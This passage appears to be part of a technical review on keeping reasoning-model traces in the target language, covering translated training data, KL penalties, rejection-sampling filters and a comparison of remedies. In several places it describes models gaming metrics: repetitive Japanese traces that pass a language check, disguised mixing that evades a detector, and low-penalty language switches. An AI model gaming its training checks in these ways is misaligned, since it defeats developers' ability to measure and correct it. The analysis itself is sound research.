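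The translations also had cruder faults. In 3.1% to 4.4% of them, the translation model had copied its own instructions into the text, usually at the beginning of the trace. Long passages in capital letters appeared in 5.4% of the German examples, compared with 0.005% of the English originals. About 77% of the translations passed every automatic check, compared with 97% of the English examples.

Gurgurov and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty examples they found. If the copied instructions had stayed in, the model might have learned to begin its reasoning with a list of rules for translators. But no human annotators validated the translations, and the program that rated the finished text gave more weight to content and structure than to fluency. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that subtle translationese may remain.

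Translated examples can still give better accuracy. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on traces translated from English outperformed models fine-tuned on traces that large reasoning models had written directly in the target language. One likely reason is that the reasoning models themselves were much weaker outside English. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning in the target language instead of English lowered accuracy by 28.8% on average. Mistakes in the traces they wrote may have harmed training more than awkward translation did.

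The Greek team did the opposite and had commercial models solve each problem afresh in Greek, because it found that a translation model tends to return a tidy summary of a trace rather than a translation. It discarded solutions with wrong answers. A judge then rated the fine-tuned models' Greek as more grammatical than the original models' Greek. Barua and colleagues' result is about accuracy rather than grammar, so both results could be right.

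### Repetition

Fine-tuning on target-language traces made Wang, Liu and colleagues' comparison models repeat themselves in some languages, and the problem was worst in Japanese. On the second mathematics test, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote 96.1% of its steps in Japanese but answered only 0.6% of the questions correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 99.0% and 0.4%.

This is a documented form of shallow compliance, and it can occur without a reward to exploit. A trace that repeats one Japanese sentence until it runs out of space is consistent in language but gives the reader no information. An evaluation based on language alone would have rated the Japanese models among the best.

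Reinforcement learning can fix looping, because a response stuck in a loop rarely reaches the right answer and so rarely earns the accuracy reward. When Wang, Liu and colleagues continued training the smaller model with accuracy rewards and a small bonus for using the right language, its Japanese accuracy rose from 0.6% to 67.4%.

### Reasoning rewritten after the fact

DeepSeek's examples have a further weakness. R1-Zero found the answers, but R1 learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote with a successful solution already in its context. Suppose R1-Zero tried three ways to factor an expression and only the third worked. DeepSeek-V3 might drop the first two to make the trace readable. R1 would then learn to state the right factorization immediately, which it cannot do on a new problem without the kind of search that DeepSeek-V3 removed.

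*DeepSeek-R1* does not report how often this happened. Its published prompt for the worked solutions forbids new reasoning steps, but that rule applied to the text after the trace. The paper describes the answer check as coming before the rewriting, so only the human annotators could catch a mistake that DeepSeek-V3 introduced.

The Greek team found a related problem in its own data. In its first set of examples, 72% of the traces were numbered write-ups that justified a conclusion instead of showing how to reach it. The team devised a score from 0 to 1 to detect this:

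S = 0.40b + 0.25v + 0.25p + 0.10ℓ

Here b measures phrases that signal backtracking and v measures phrases that signal checking, while p is the share of prose rather than numbered lists and ℓ is length. A public set of human-written explanations, translated into Greek, scored 0.27, compared with 0.68 for new traces that a language model wrote for the same questions.

But when the team trained a model on examples with high scores, the model did no better than one trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. The score counts signs of searching, which a language model can produce without searching, just as it can copy the word "wait".

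If a model solves each problem in the target language, as the Greek and Turkish teams had it do, the training example is at least the text the model wrote before its answer. Later reinforcement learning also helps when examples have been rewritten, because a trace that omits necessary steps tends to end in a wrong answer. But it does not train the model to restore steps that only a reader needs.

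## The KL penalty toward a reference model

A model can learn to reason in the right language during cold-start fine-tuning and lose the habit during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty works against such changes by charging the model for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from earlier in training. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

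KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of a response y under the model in training, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The formula has no term for language, so a switch from Ukrainian to English raises the divergence only if the reference rarely makes that switch.

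No one can sum over every possible response, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens the model has written. For each token yₜ, it computes

kₜ = rₜ − log rₜ − 1, where rₜ = p_ref(yₜ) / p(yₜ)

Both probabilities depend on the question and the preceding tokens. GRPO subtracts β × kₜ from the training objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty. kₜ is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. *DeepSeek-V3.2* writes the formula per token, as here, while *DeepSeek-R1* writes it for whole responses.

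A simpler estimate is −log rₜ, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. This estimate is negative whenever the trained model gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains, GRPO's estimate has the same average but is never negative.

### Early work on language drift

Dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning had a similar problem years before reasoning models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first imitated human dialogues and then practiced against each other, rewarded by the value of the items they won. When training updated both agents, their messages diverged from human language, so the team kept one agent fixed and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four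 reinforcement-learning updates.

This had the same purpose as a KL penalty. The trained agent still predicted human messages slightly less well than the purely imitative one. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse language, and the same ambiguity affects any measure of distance from a reference model.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured the drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward depended only on how well the second produced the correct German. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, but the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

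The researchers then added a reward for messages that a separate English language model considered likely. This brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training text, and the German improved too. But a message can be likely English and still fail to convey the intended meaning. In an invented example, the agent has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and writes that democracy is a political system. A further reward for matching a picture of the scene raised the English score again.

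*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) tested a KL penalty in the same translation game. Minimizing the divergence amounts to maximizing two things, the probability of the text under the reference and the variety of the model's own output. With the penalty, both the German and the English were worse than with no constraint. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the variety term, and when they removed it, both scores rose above those of the unconstrained agent. Their reference was a separate model trained on image captions, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty toward an earlier version of the agent.

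Preventing language drift is still one of the reasons for using a KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside preventing over-optimization of the reward and the loss of earlier skills.

### The cost of one switch to English

The figures below illustrate the formula and do not come from a trained model. Suppose a trace in Ukrainian reaches a point where the reference would begin an English sentence with probability 0.001, while the model in training does so with probability 0.5. Then r is 0.002, and the estimate is

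0.002 + 6.215 − 1 ≈ 5.2 nats

With a coefficient of 0.001, as in R1-Zero's training, the penalty is about 0.005. By comparison, a correct English answer in the earlier Ukrainian example had an advantage of +1, which applies to every token of the response.

After the switch, the preceding text is partly English, so the reference also gives English words a high probability. If the next word has a probability of 0.80 under the reference and 0.82 under the trained model, it adds 0.0003 nats to the penalty. A thousand such words would add 0.3 nats, far less than the switch itself.

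The penalty therefore depends mainly on how often the trace changes language. Each switch adds to it, so a trace that moves back and forth is penalized more than one that turns to English once and stays there. A word-share reward has the opposite weakness, since it deters scattered foreign words less than a complete switch.

The penalty also depends on where the switch happens. After a formula or a quoted English term, the reference model might give an English word a probability of 0.2. Raising that to 0.5 adds only about 0.3 nats to the KL divergence. In principle, a model could keep its penalty low by switching languages at such points, though no one has documented this.

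The penalty also doesn't measure whether the text means anything. Fluent Ukrainian filler incurs little penalty if the reference model assigns it high probability, just as an English language model would assign high probability to the sentence about democracy. A model could therefore stay close to its reference in style while producing a trace that explains nothing.

### How strong the penalty would have to be

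A simplified calculation shows what coefficient could prevent a switch to English. Treat the language of the trace as a single choice, and assume that the model's accuracy in each language stays fixed. Let q be the probability of English under the reference, and let the gap be the accuracy in English minus the accuracy in Ukrainian. The expected accuracy reward minus the exact KL penalty is greatest when

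odds of English = q / (1 − q) × e^(gap / β)

In the Ukrainian example, the gap is 0.5. If q and β are both 0.001, the exponent is 500, so the best policy writes almost everything in English. Keeping English below half of the responses would require a coefficient above 0.072, or 72 times R1-Zero's. This is only a rough estimate because the calculation leaves out how GRPO scales rewards and averages over tokens.

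The result also depends on the reference. If half of the reference's responses are in English, matching the starting mix in the original example, q is 0.5 and English ends up above half at any coefficient. Even with β at 1, its share would be 62%. The penalty can hold a model near the reference's mix of languages, but it does not push the model to be more consistent than the reference. A cold-started model that already keeps to the target language is therefore a better reference than a base model.

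A coefficient large enough to prevent the switch would also limit useful changes. Suppose the reference model uses a particular method to check its work in one response out of 1,000, and the method raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. As with English, the formula gives a threshold of 0.072, and a coefficient above that would keep the method in fewer than half of the responses. A language reward doesn't have this side effect, because it leaves the model free to change its methods.

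DeepSeek's experience fits this calculation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in areas such as mathematics.

### Penalties in trained models

The table shows how five projects combined the penalty with a language reward.

| Training run | KL coefficient | Reference model | Language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
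| R1-Zero | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | None |
| R1, first round of reinforcement learning | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Share of target-language words |
| Magistral | No penalty | None | 0.1 for matching languages |
| Korean Qwen3 | 0 | No effect at this coefficient | 0.2 for Korean |
| PCS | 0.001 | Replaced when the KL loss passed 0.2 | 0.1 for reaching the threshold |
| Dobler and colleagues | No penalty | None | 0.5 for the rewarded language, if correct |

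R1-Zero mixed languages despite its KL penalty. Over its 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero about 25 times. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability.

These replacements let a model drift in small steps. Suppose the probability of switching to English rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.1 and then to 0.5, and the developers replace the reference after each rise. The penalty for a switch never exceeds 1.4 nats, compared with 5.2 under the original reference, and it returns to zero at each replacement. After the last replacement, the reference also switches to English half the time.

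For the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek kept the same KL coefficient and the same schedule for replacing the reference model, but added the language reward. It evidently did not expect a penalty of this size to solve language mixing by itself. The penalty may still have reduced the mixing, but DeepSeek published no run of R1-Zero without it for comparison.

Mistral went further and removed the penalty. According to *Magistral*, models trained with GRPO diverge substantially from the reference anyway, and the penalty's benefit did not justify the computation needed to keep a second model for comparison. The model still followed the user's language, helped by its language bonus and system prompt. Dobler and colleagues also trained without a penalty, and their language reward still kept nearly all traces in the training language. A model can therefore stay in its language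 without a KL penalty if it has a suitable reward.

The KL penalty cannot explain why the Korean model trained by Lee, Kim and colleagues kept reasoning in Korean. They write that they maintained a penalty to keep the model near its fine-tuned version, and their diagram of the training loop includes one. But in describing the training settings, they report that they set the coefficient to 0 at the start, which removes the penalty, and never needed to raise it. They observed that the model stayed close to its fine-tuned style on its own.

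GRPO also limits change through clipping, which can slow a change of language but not prevent it. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set factor since the model wrote the response, but this limit resets when the model writes new responses. Mistral set the factor at 1.26 to 1.28, which would still let a token's probability rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 27 updates. DeepSeek's setting for R1 was looser, corresponding to a factor of 11.

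### When the change of language is intended

PCS gradually raises the required share of target-language steps, so training has to move the model away from its mostly English starting point. The KL penalty opposes that move, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that an initial KL constraint made the change of language less efficient.

They therefore replaced the reference with the current model whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, and then applied a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. If that loss is averaged over tokens, as in GRPO's formula, a value of 0.2 would correspond to one 5.2-nat switch every 26 tokens. Each new reference already used the languages the model had learned to use, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back toward English.

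When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed both the replacements and the penalty, performance dropped substantially. They attribute the drop to unstable learning, because a model trained to write almost entirely in the target language tends to drift from its earlier behavior late in training. On this account, the penalty helps by keeping the model at each stage close to the model from the previous stage.

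The experiment tests the two measures only together. A run with the penalty and a fixed reference model would show how much replacing the reference model contributed. It is also unclear why PCS needed a penalty when Magistral did not. One possible reason is that PCS's language requirement keeps rising during training, while Magistral's stayed the same.

The slow start is nonetheless the best sign that a KL penalty can affect the language of a trace. If the penalty can delay a change that the reward encourages, it can probably delay an unwanted one too.

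### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction to the estimate

The penalty's effect on a token's probability during training depends on both its coefficient and its slope. The slope is how fast the penalty changes as the token becomes more likely. For GRPO's estimate, the slope with respect to log p is 1 − r. At the switch to English, where r is 0.002, the slope is 0.998. It would stay below 1 even if the reference model gave the English word a probability of one in a billion.

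According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the underlying difference is that the gradient of GRPO's penalty is linear in the probability ratio, while the gradient of the KL divergence is logarithmic. The paper also notes that the penalty is an unbiased estimate of the divergence only if the model has not changed since it generated the responses. Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses.

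DeepSeek-V3.2's training corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it:

corrected kₜ = [p(yₜ) / p_old(yₜ)] × (rₜ − log rₜ − 1)

Before the first update on a batch, the ratio in square brackets is 1, so the penalty is unchanged, but its slope becomes −log r. The table gives the values for the switch to English and for a rare return to Ukrainian once the model reasons mostly in English. A positive slope makes the token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

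| Token the model wrote | Probability under the reference | Probability under the model | Original slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, after Ukrainian text | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Ukrainian, where English is now usual | 0.999 | 0.01 | −98.9 | −4.6 |

With the original estimate, the penalty pulls weakly on each English token and very hard on the occasional Ukrainian one. The strong pull is in the right direction, but it comes only when the model writes a Ukrainian token, once in a hundred attempts in this example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the estimate gives such tokens disproportionately large, unbounded weights, and that the resulting noisy updates lower the quality of later responses and destabilize training.

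The correction evens out the pull toward the reference model and makes it about six times as strong at the switch to English. With a coefficient of 0.001, the pull there is still only 0.006, compared with an advantage of around 1. DeepSeek made the change to stabilize training and kept a separate language reward for V3.2.

It also matters where developers apply the penalty. In PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives, they usually subtract it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this makes the penalty accumulate over a response and may discourage long reasoning. GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

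Shah and colleagues compared these choices by training Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. The simple estimate, −log r, gave the correct gradient when they subtracted it from the reward, and the resulting models performed better. When they put the same estimate in the loss, its gradient averaged out to zero, so in theory it should act like no penalty, whatever the coefficient. Some of those runs became unstable. GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss, although its gradient was biased, but training collapsed when they used it in the reward. Two projects can therefore report the same coefficient even though the penalty affects their models very differently.

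Shah and colleagues also varied the coefficient, but they compared accuracy and stability rather than the language of the traces. No published experiment appears to have varied the coefficient while measuring language consistency. Researchers could do this by training the same model with coefficients from 0 to about 0.1, no language reward, and a fixed reference that reasons in the target language. Tracking both accuracy and language would show whether any coefficient prevents the switch to English without also preventing the model from learning to reason better.

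## Filtering mixed-language traces by rejection sampling

Rejection sampling filters text that a model has already written, whereas language rewards and KL penalties change a model during reinforcement learning. Developers have the model answer each question several times, discard the responses that fail certain tests, and fine-tune a model on the rest. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) describes the basic form, in which the only test is whether the answer is correct. To get readable traces, developers add tests of language and layout.

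### How DeepSeek filtered R1's traces

DeepSeek relied on rejection sampling most heavily in R1's third training stage, when it discarded wrong answers, as well as traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" after the first round of reinforcement learning with the language reward. When rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference answer.

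About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek's breakdown lists roughly 395,000 in mathematics, 211,000 in programming, and 10,000 each in logic and in science and engineering. Creating all of R1's fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for training R1.

DeepSeek did not publish how it detected mixed languages in these traces or how many traces it rejected. The layout tests are also only rough measures of readability. In one of DeepSeek's published programming examples, the trace contains several lines of Python that are not marked as a code block, although the code in the answer is. If the filter looked for code-block marks, a trace full of unmarked code could pass. A model could also meet the paragraph rule by adding line breaks without making the trace clearer.

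### Language filters in other model reports

Alibaba used a similar filter in the cold-start stage of training its Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team used an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to generate several responses to each question, then removed those with "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts", wrong answers, guesswork, or a reasoning trace that didn't match the summary after it. The word "inappropriate" suggests that some mixing, such as a technical term from another language, was acceptable.

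Filtering out mixed-language traces does not keep a model reasoning in the user's language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a Japanese version of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Only 34% of its traces contained any hiragana, a script that appears in almost every Japanese sentence. The share of traces written in Japanese may be even lower, because an English trace that quotes one Japanese phrase would count toward the 34%. This is weak evidence about Alibaba's filter, because the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the output of larger ones.

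For *Olmo 3* (2025), an English-language reasoning model, the Allen Institute for AI collected traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and removed every response in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. This filter removed 0.04% of the largest collection, which had 1.2 million responses, and 1.17% of a set of instruction-following responses from QwQ-32B.

These low rates don't show that mixing was rare. An English response of 10,000 characters could contain 499 Chinese ones, enough for several paragraphs, and still pass. A response in Russian would pass too, since the rule counts only Chinese characters.

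Developers may also have to filter the output of models that learned from filtered traces. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes sampling 16 responses per mathematics problem and discarding any that switched languages partway through. One of the two models that generated the responses was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's filtered data.

Some teams have a language model grade the traces. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model that reasons about images of the physical world, follows DeepSeek's recipe. The trained model generates four traces per question, a critic model rejects poor ones, and the team retrains an earlier checkpoint on the rest. The critic grades coherence, repetition, and whether each step fits the image. A critic instructed to check for language mixing could detect cases that a character count misses.

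### How a filter differs from a reward

A language reward can give a correct mixed-language response a negative advantage, which makes the response less likely, whereas a filter only leaves it out of the training data. Filtering makes foreign words less likely indirectly. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in the kept traces, which lowers the probability of the alternatives because the probabilities at each point add up to 1. If the kept traces always continue in English after "therefore", a Chinese continuation becomes rarer there. This effect may not extend to French questions if the kept traces include no French.

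A filter also gives a model less opportunity than a reward does to exploit the language test. The filter runs after the model has finished writing, so the model cannot adapt to it within a round. With a reward, thousands of updates reinforce whatever scores well.

Repeated rounds restore that pressure. Suppose 1% of a model's traces mix languages in a way the detector misses, and the rest are in one language. The mixed traces are correct 80% of the time and the others 40%. After one round of filtering, the mixed share of the kept traces is

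(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2%

If the fine-tuned model reproduces that share and the team repeats the process, the ratio of mixed to single-language traces doubles each time. After seven rounds, 56% of the traces are mixed. By then the procedure resembles reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward in *LANG*. No one has documented a model drifting this way under a language filter.

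A single round of rejection sampling can still pass on an exploit that the model learned earlier. If the filter uses the same detector as the reward, it accepts the same disguised mixing. For example, M-Thinker's Thai trace containing English and Chinese phrases would pass any filter that runs langdetect on the whole response. A filter therefore helps most when its language test differs from the reward's.

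### Why hard problems drop out

Mixing is more common on harder problems, so a language filter rejects more of their traces. Suppose a team has 1,000 correct traces for hard problems and 1,000 for easy ones. If 30% of the hard traces and 90% of the easy ones pass the filter, 300 hard traces and 900 easy ones remain. Hard problems' share of the traces falls from 50% to 25%.

Differences in trace length alone could produce pass rates like these. If each paragraph has a 1% chance of containing a foreign phrase, a 10-paragraph trace passes a strict filter about 90% of the time and a 120-paragraph trace about 30%. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview's longer traces also switched languages slightly more often per token, which would widen the gap. Even among solutions to one hard problem, the filter would tend to keep the shortest.

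Other common tests also shift the data toward easier questions. A check for correct answers removes more responses to hard questions. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also favors questions on which the sampled responses agree, and these will usually be easier.

Teams can reduce the imbalance by sampling more responses and keeping one trace per problem. With four correct traces for each problem, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, for a hard problem and nearly 100% for an easy one. Hard problems then make up 43% of the data, or 49% with eight correct traces per problem. This calculation assumes that every hard problem has the same 30% pass rate. Even with more sampling, the filter would still remove any problem that the model can solve only by switching languages.

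DeepSeek did not report how difficult the problems left after filtering were. But the model it fine-tuned on them scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the model that had written the traces, so enough competition-level reasoning remained. DeepSeek published no comparison with unfiltered traces, so it is unclear whether filtering hurt performance.

### Translating traces instead of discarding them

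A team can also translate a correct trace that fails the language test. In the example above, translating the 700 rejected hard traces and the 100 rejected easy ones would restore the even split. DeepSeek used translation when it prepared R1's cold-start examples.

Translated traces need a separate filter. When Gurgurov and colleagues translated English examples into four languages, the most common failure was a translated question followed by an untranslated trace. A single label for the whole example could miss this, so they ran fastText separately on the question, the trace, the answer and individual paragraphs. They counted an example as partly untranslated if at least a quarter of its paragraphs were clearly in another language, so a trace with a fifth of its paragraphs in English could still pass.

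They also exempted questions that asked for another language, because rejecting every language mismatch would have deleted all the translation exercises. A separate check compared each final answer with the English original, which catches some errors that a language classifier cannot.

One advantage of discarding mixed-language traces over translating them is that the model wrote all the remaining text while solving the problem. If a model found the key step in Chinese, it may be less able to find that step in English, even after fine-tuning on a translation. Translating only the foreign passages would at least keep the model's wording in the rest of the trace.

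### Mixing that remained in DeepSeek-R1

Despite R1's filter, DeepSeek again observed frequent language mixing during the second round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

Wang and colleagues tested the finished model on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The puzzles were in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. FastText labeled each line of the traces, and a line counted as unknown if the classifier's confidence was below 0.5, as usually happened with lines of symbols or several languages. The measure of mixing was again the entropy of the line languages:

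H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of lines in language l. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.33 if a tenth of the lines are in a second language. R1's entropy averaged 0.15 over the six languages.

Wang and colleagues also compared three of R1's distilled models with the models DeepSeek had built them from. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used for R1, including the filtered traces. It didn't apply reinforcement learning afterward, so the distilled models show the effect of those examples more directly than R1 does.

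| Model | French | Hindi | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Distilled from R1 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Distilled from R1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
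| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Distilled from R1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Average entropy rose in all three pairs, as did the entropy for French and Hindi. The largest exception among the other languages was Chinese, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* supports this, describing the mathematics and general examples as mainly in those two languages. Removing mixed traces from such a collection gives a model cleaner English and Chinese to imitate, but no practice reasoning at length in French or Hindi.

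Li and colleagues' results on Chinese mathematics problems fit this explanation. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched languages on 21.2% of the problems, compared with 14.8% for the original model, but only 0.24% of its tokens were in the other language, compared with 1.42% for the original. R1 switched on 27% of the problems, with 0.38% of its tokens in the other language. The remaining mixing in Chinese was therefore frequent but brief. None of the three models switched languages on the English versions of the problems.

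The entropy figures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe averaging the language shares over all the traces before computing the entropy. This way, a model that writes half its traces entirely in French and half entirely in English scores 0.69, the same as one that divides every trace equally between the two. Some of the apparent mixing in French could therefore be language reversion. Some could also be classifier error. For example, in Arabic, the distilled Llama model's traces appeared to include Persian, which uses nearly the same alphabet.

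The distilled models also differ from the original ones because DeepSeek's fine-tuning taught them to reason at length, and long traces tend to contain more language switches. A fairer test of the filter would fine-tune two copies of the same model on R1's traces, one with the mixed-language traces included and one with them removed.

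## The remedies compared on consistency and accuracy

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or two remedies and used different models and problems, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on the same models and problems. They compared PCS, their method with a rising threshold for target-language steps, with six alternatives at two model sizes, using mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

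Their main measure is the percentage of responses that are correct and have at least 90% of their steps in the target language. If the target language is Korean, for example, a correct solution written in English doesn't count.

The table gives the average over the five languages on MMATH, which combines four sets of problems, two of them from AIME.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
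|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Forced opening word | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuning on target-language traces | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy only | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Same, with a small whole-response bonus | 20.2% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker | 23.4% | 34.0% |
| PCS | 32.3% | 37.1% |

A low score can come from wrong answers or from the wrong language. The Korean results for the smaller model separate the two:

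| Method | Correct | Steps in Korean | Correct and at least 90% Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 24.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 21.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Forced opening word | 21.8% | 91.4% | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.0% | 90.2% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy only | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Small whole-response bonus | 24.3% | 89.7% | 17.1% |
| M-Thinker | 32.4% | 92.0% | 27.7% |
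| PCS | 30.1% | 96.9% | 29.5% |

Training for accuracy alone produced the most correct answers but almost no Korean. The small bonus restored the Korean but lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. M-Thinker solved more problems than PCS, but 4.7 points of its accuracy came from answers whose traces were less than 90% Korean, compared with 0.6 points for PCS.

PCS's lead depends on the model and the test. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, which were easier for the models, the smaller model scored 71.0% with PCS and 48.6% with the whole-response bonus. The larger model scored 77.1% with PCS, 74.2% with the whole-response bonus and 66.1% with M-Thinker. A developer with a capable model and moderately hard problems would therefore gain little by choosing PCS over the much simpler whole-response bonus.

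### Limits of the comparison

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed the winning method, PCS. They also chose the measure and retrained M-Thinker themselves. The measure favors PCS, whose lead over M-Thinker disappears at the looser 80% standard.

The comparison tests PCS's reward and starting data together, because the other trained models started from full target-language traces written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while PCS started from English traces with some lines translated. But the version of PCS with a continuous bonus did little better than the whole-response bonus, which suggests that the rising threshold matters more than the starting data.

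Training limited responses to 4,096 tokens, less than the average length of the mathematics traces that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The limit particularly affects the rows for the prompt instruction and the forced opening, because these controls used Alibaba's finished Qwen3 models, which tend to write long traces. Under the same limit, the unchanged Qwen3-8B solved only 24.2% of the English MMATH problems, compared with 46.1% for the model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained for accuracy alone. Many of Qwen3's traces were probably cut off before they finished.

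Both models are also small. Wang, Liu and colleagues leave larger models and traces of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens to future work.

### Instructions and forced openings

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply. Wang, Liu and colleagues told the models, in the language of the question, to reason and answer in that language. On MMATH, the share of Qwen3-4B's steps that were in the target language rose by only two or three percentage points.

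The instruction did change accuracy, but the language of the reasoning had little to do with it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Korean MMLU-ProX questions rose from 38.3% to 67.5%, although three-quarters of its steps were still not in Korean. Swings of this size make the unchanged Qwen3 models a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by reasoning in a particular language.

Other models are easier to steer with prompts. *LANG* reports that one prompting method raised the language consistency of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MMATH from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5 may have been easier to steer because it is an ordinary chat model without Qwen3's long training in English reasoning.

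In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of instruction can work in one language and fail in another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in Chinese or German. Without language control, both models completely stopped using the language of their training problems. Adding an instruction brought the Chinese-trained model to 99.6% consistency on Chinese questions, but the German-trained model stayed at 0.0% on German ones.

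Forcing the trace to begin with "Okay" in the target language is far more reliable, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 25.9% on MMLU-ProX, but by only half a point on MMATH, where the model was already getting about three-quarters of the problems wrong.

A short round of training can make openings work for more languages. *x1* had each model translate its own traces for 200 questions into 30 languages, then fine-tuned it on the translations, each starting with a tag that named its language. The finished Qwen3-based models kept to the named language in 92% to 100% of traces on grade-school problems, even in Swahili, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

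### Sampling settings and training languages

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested two controls that leave the reward unchanged, both on the run in which Llama-3.2-3B had switched from Ukrainian to English.

One remedy is to lower the temperature or use top-p sampling while the model generates responses for training, which narrows its choice of words. A top-p setting of 0.8 keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities add up to 80%.

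The other control adds translations of the same problems in more languages. Its results look encouraging on GSM8K but not on the harder MATH500.

| Training run | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Ukrainian problems, normal sampling | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
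| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| Top-p 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

On GSM8K, narrower sampling kept more than half of the improvement from training. On MATH500 it kept almost none, with gains of 0.2 to 1.8 points compared with 12.0 for the run that switched to English. The four-language mix ended below its starting score. Llama apparently applied what it had learned from easy Ukrainian problems to hard ones only when it reasoned in English.

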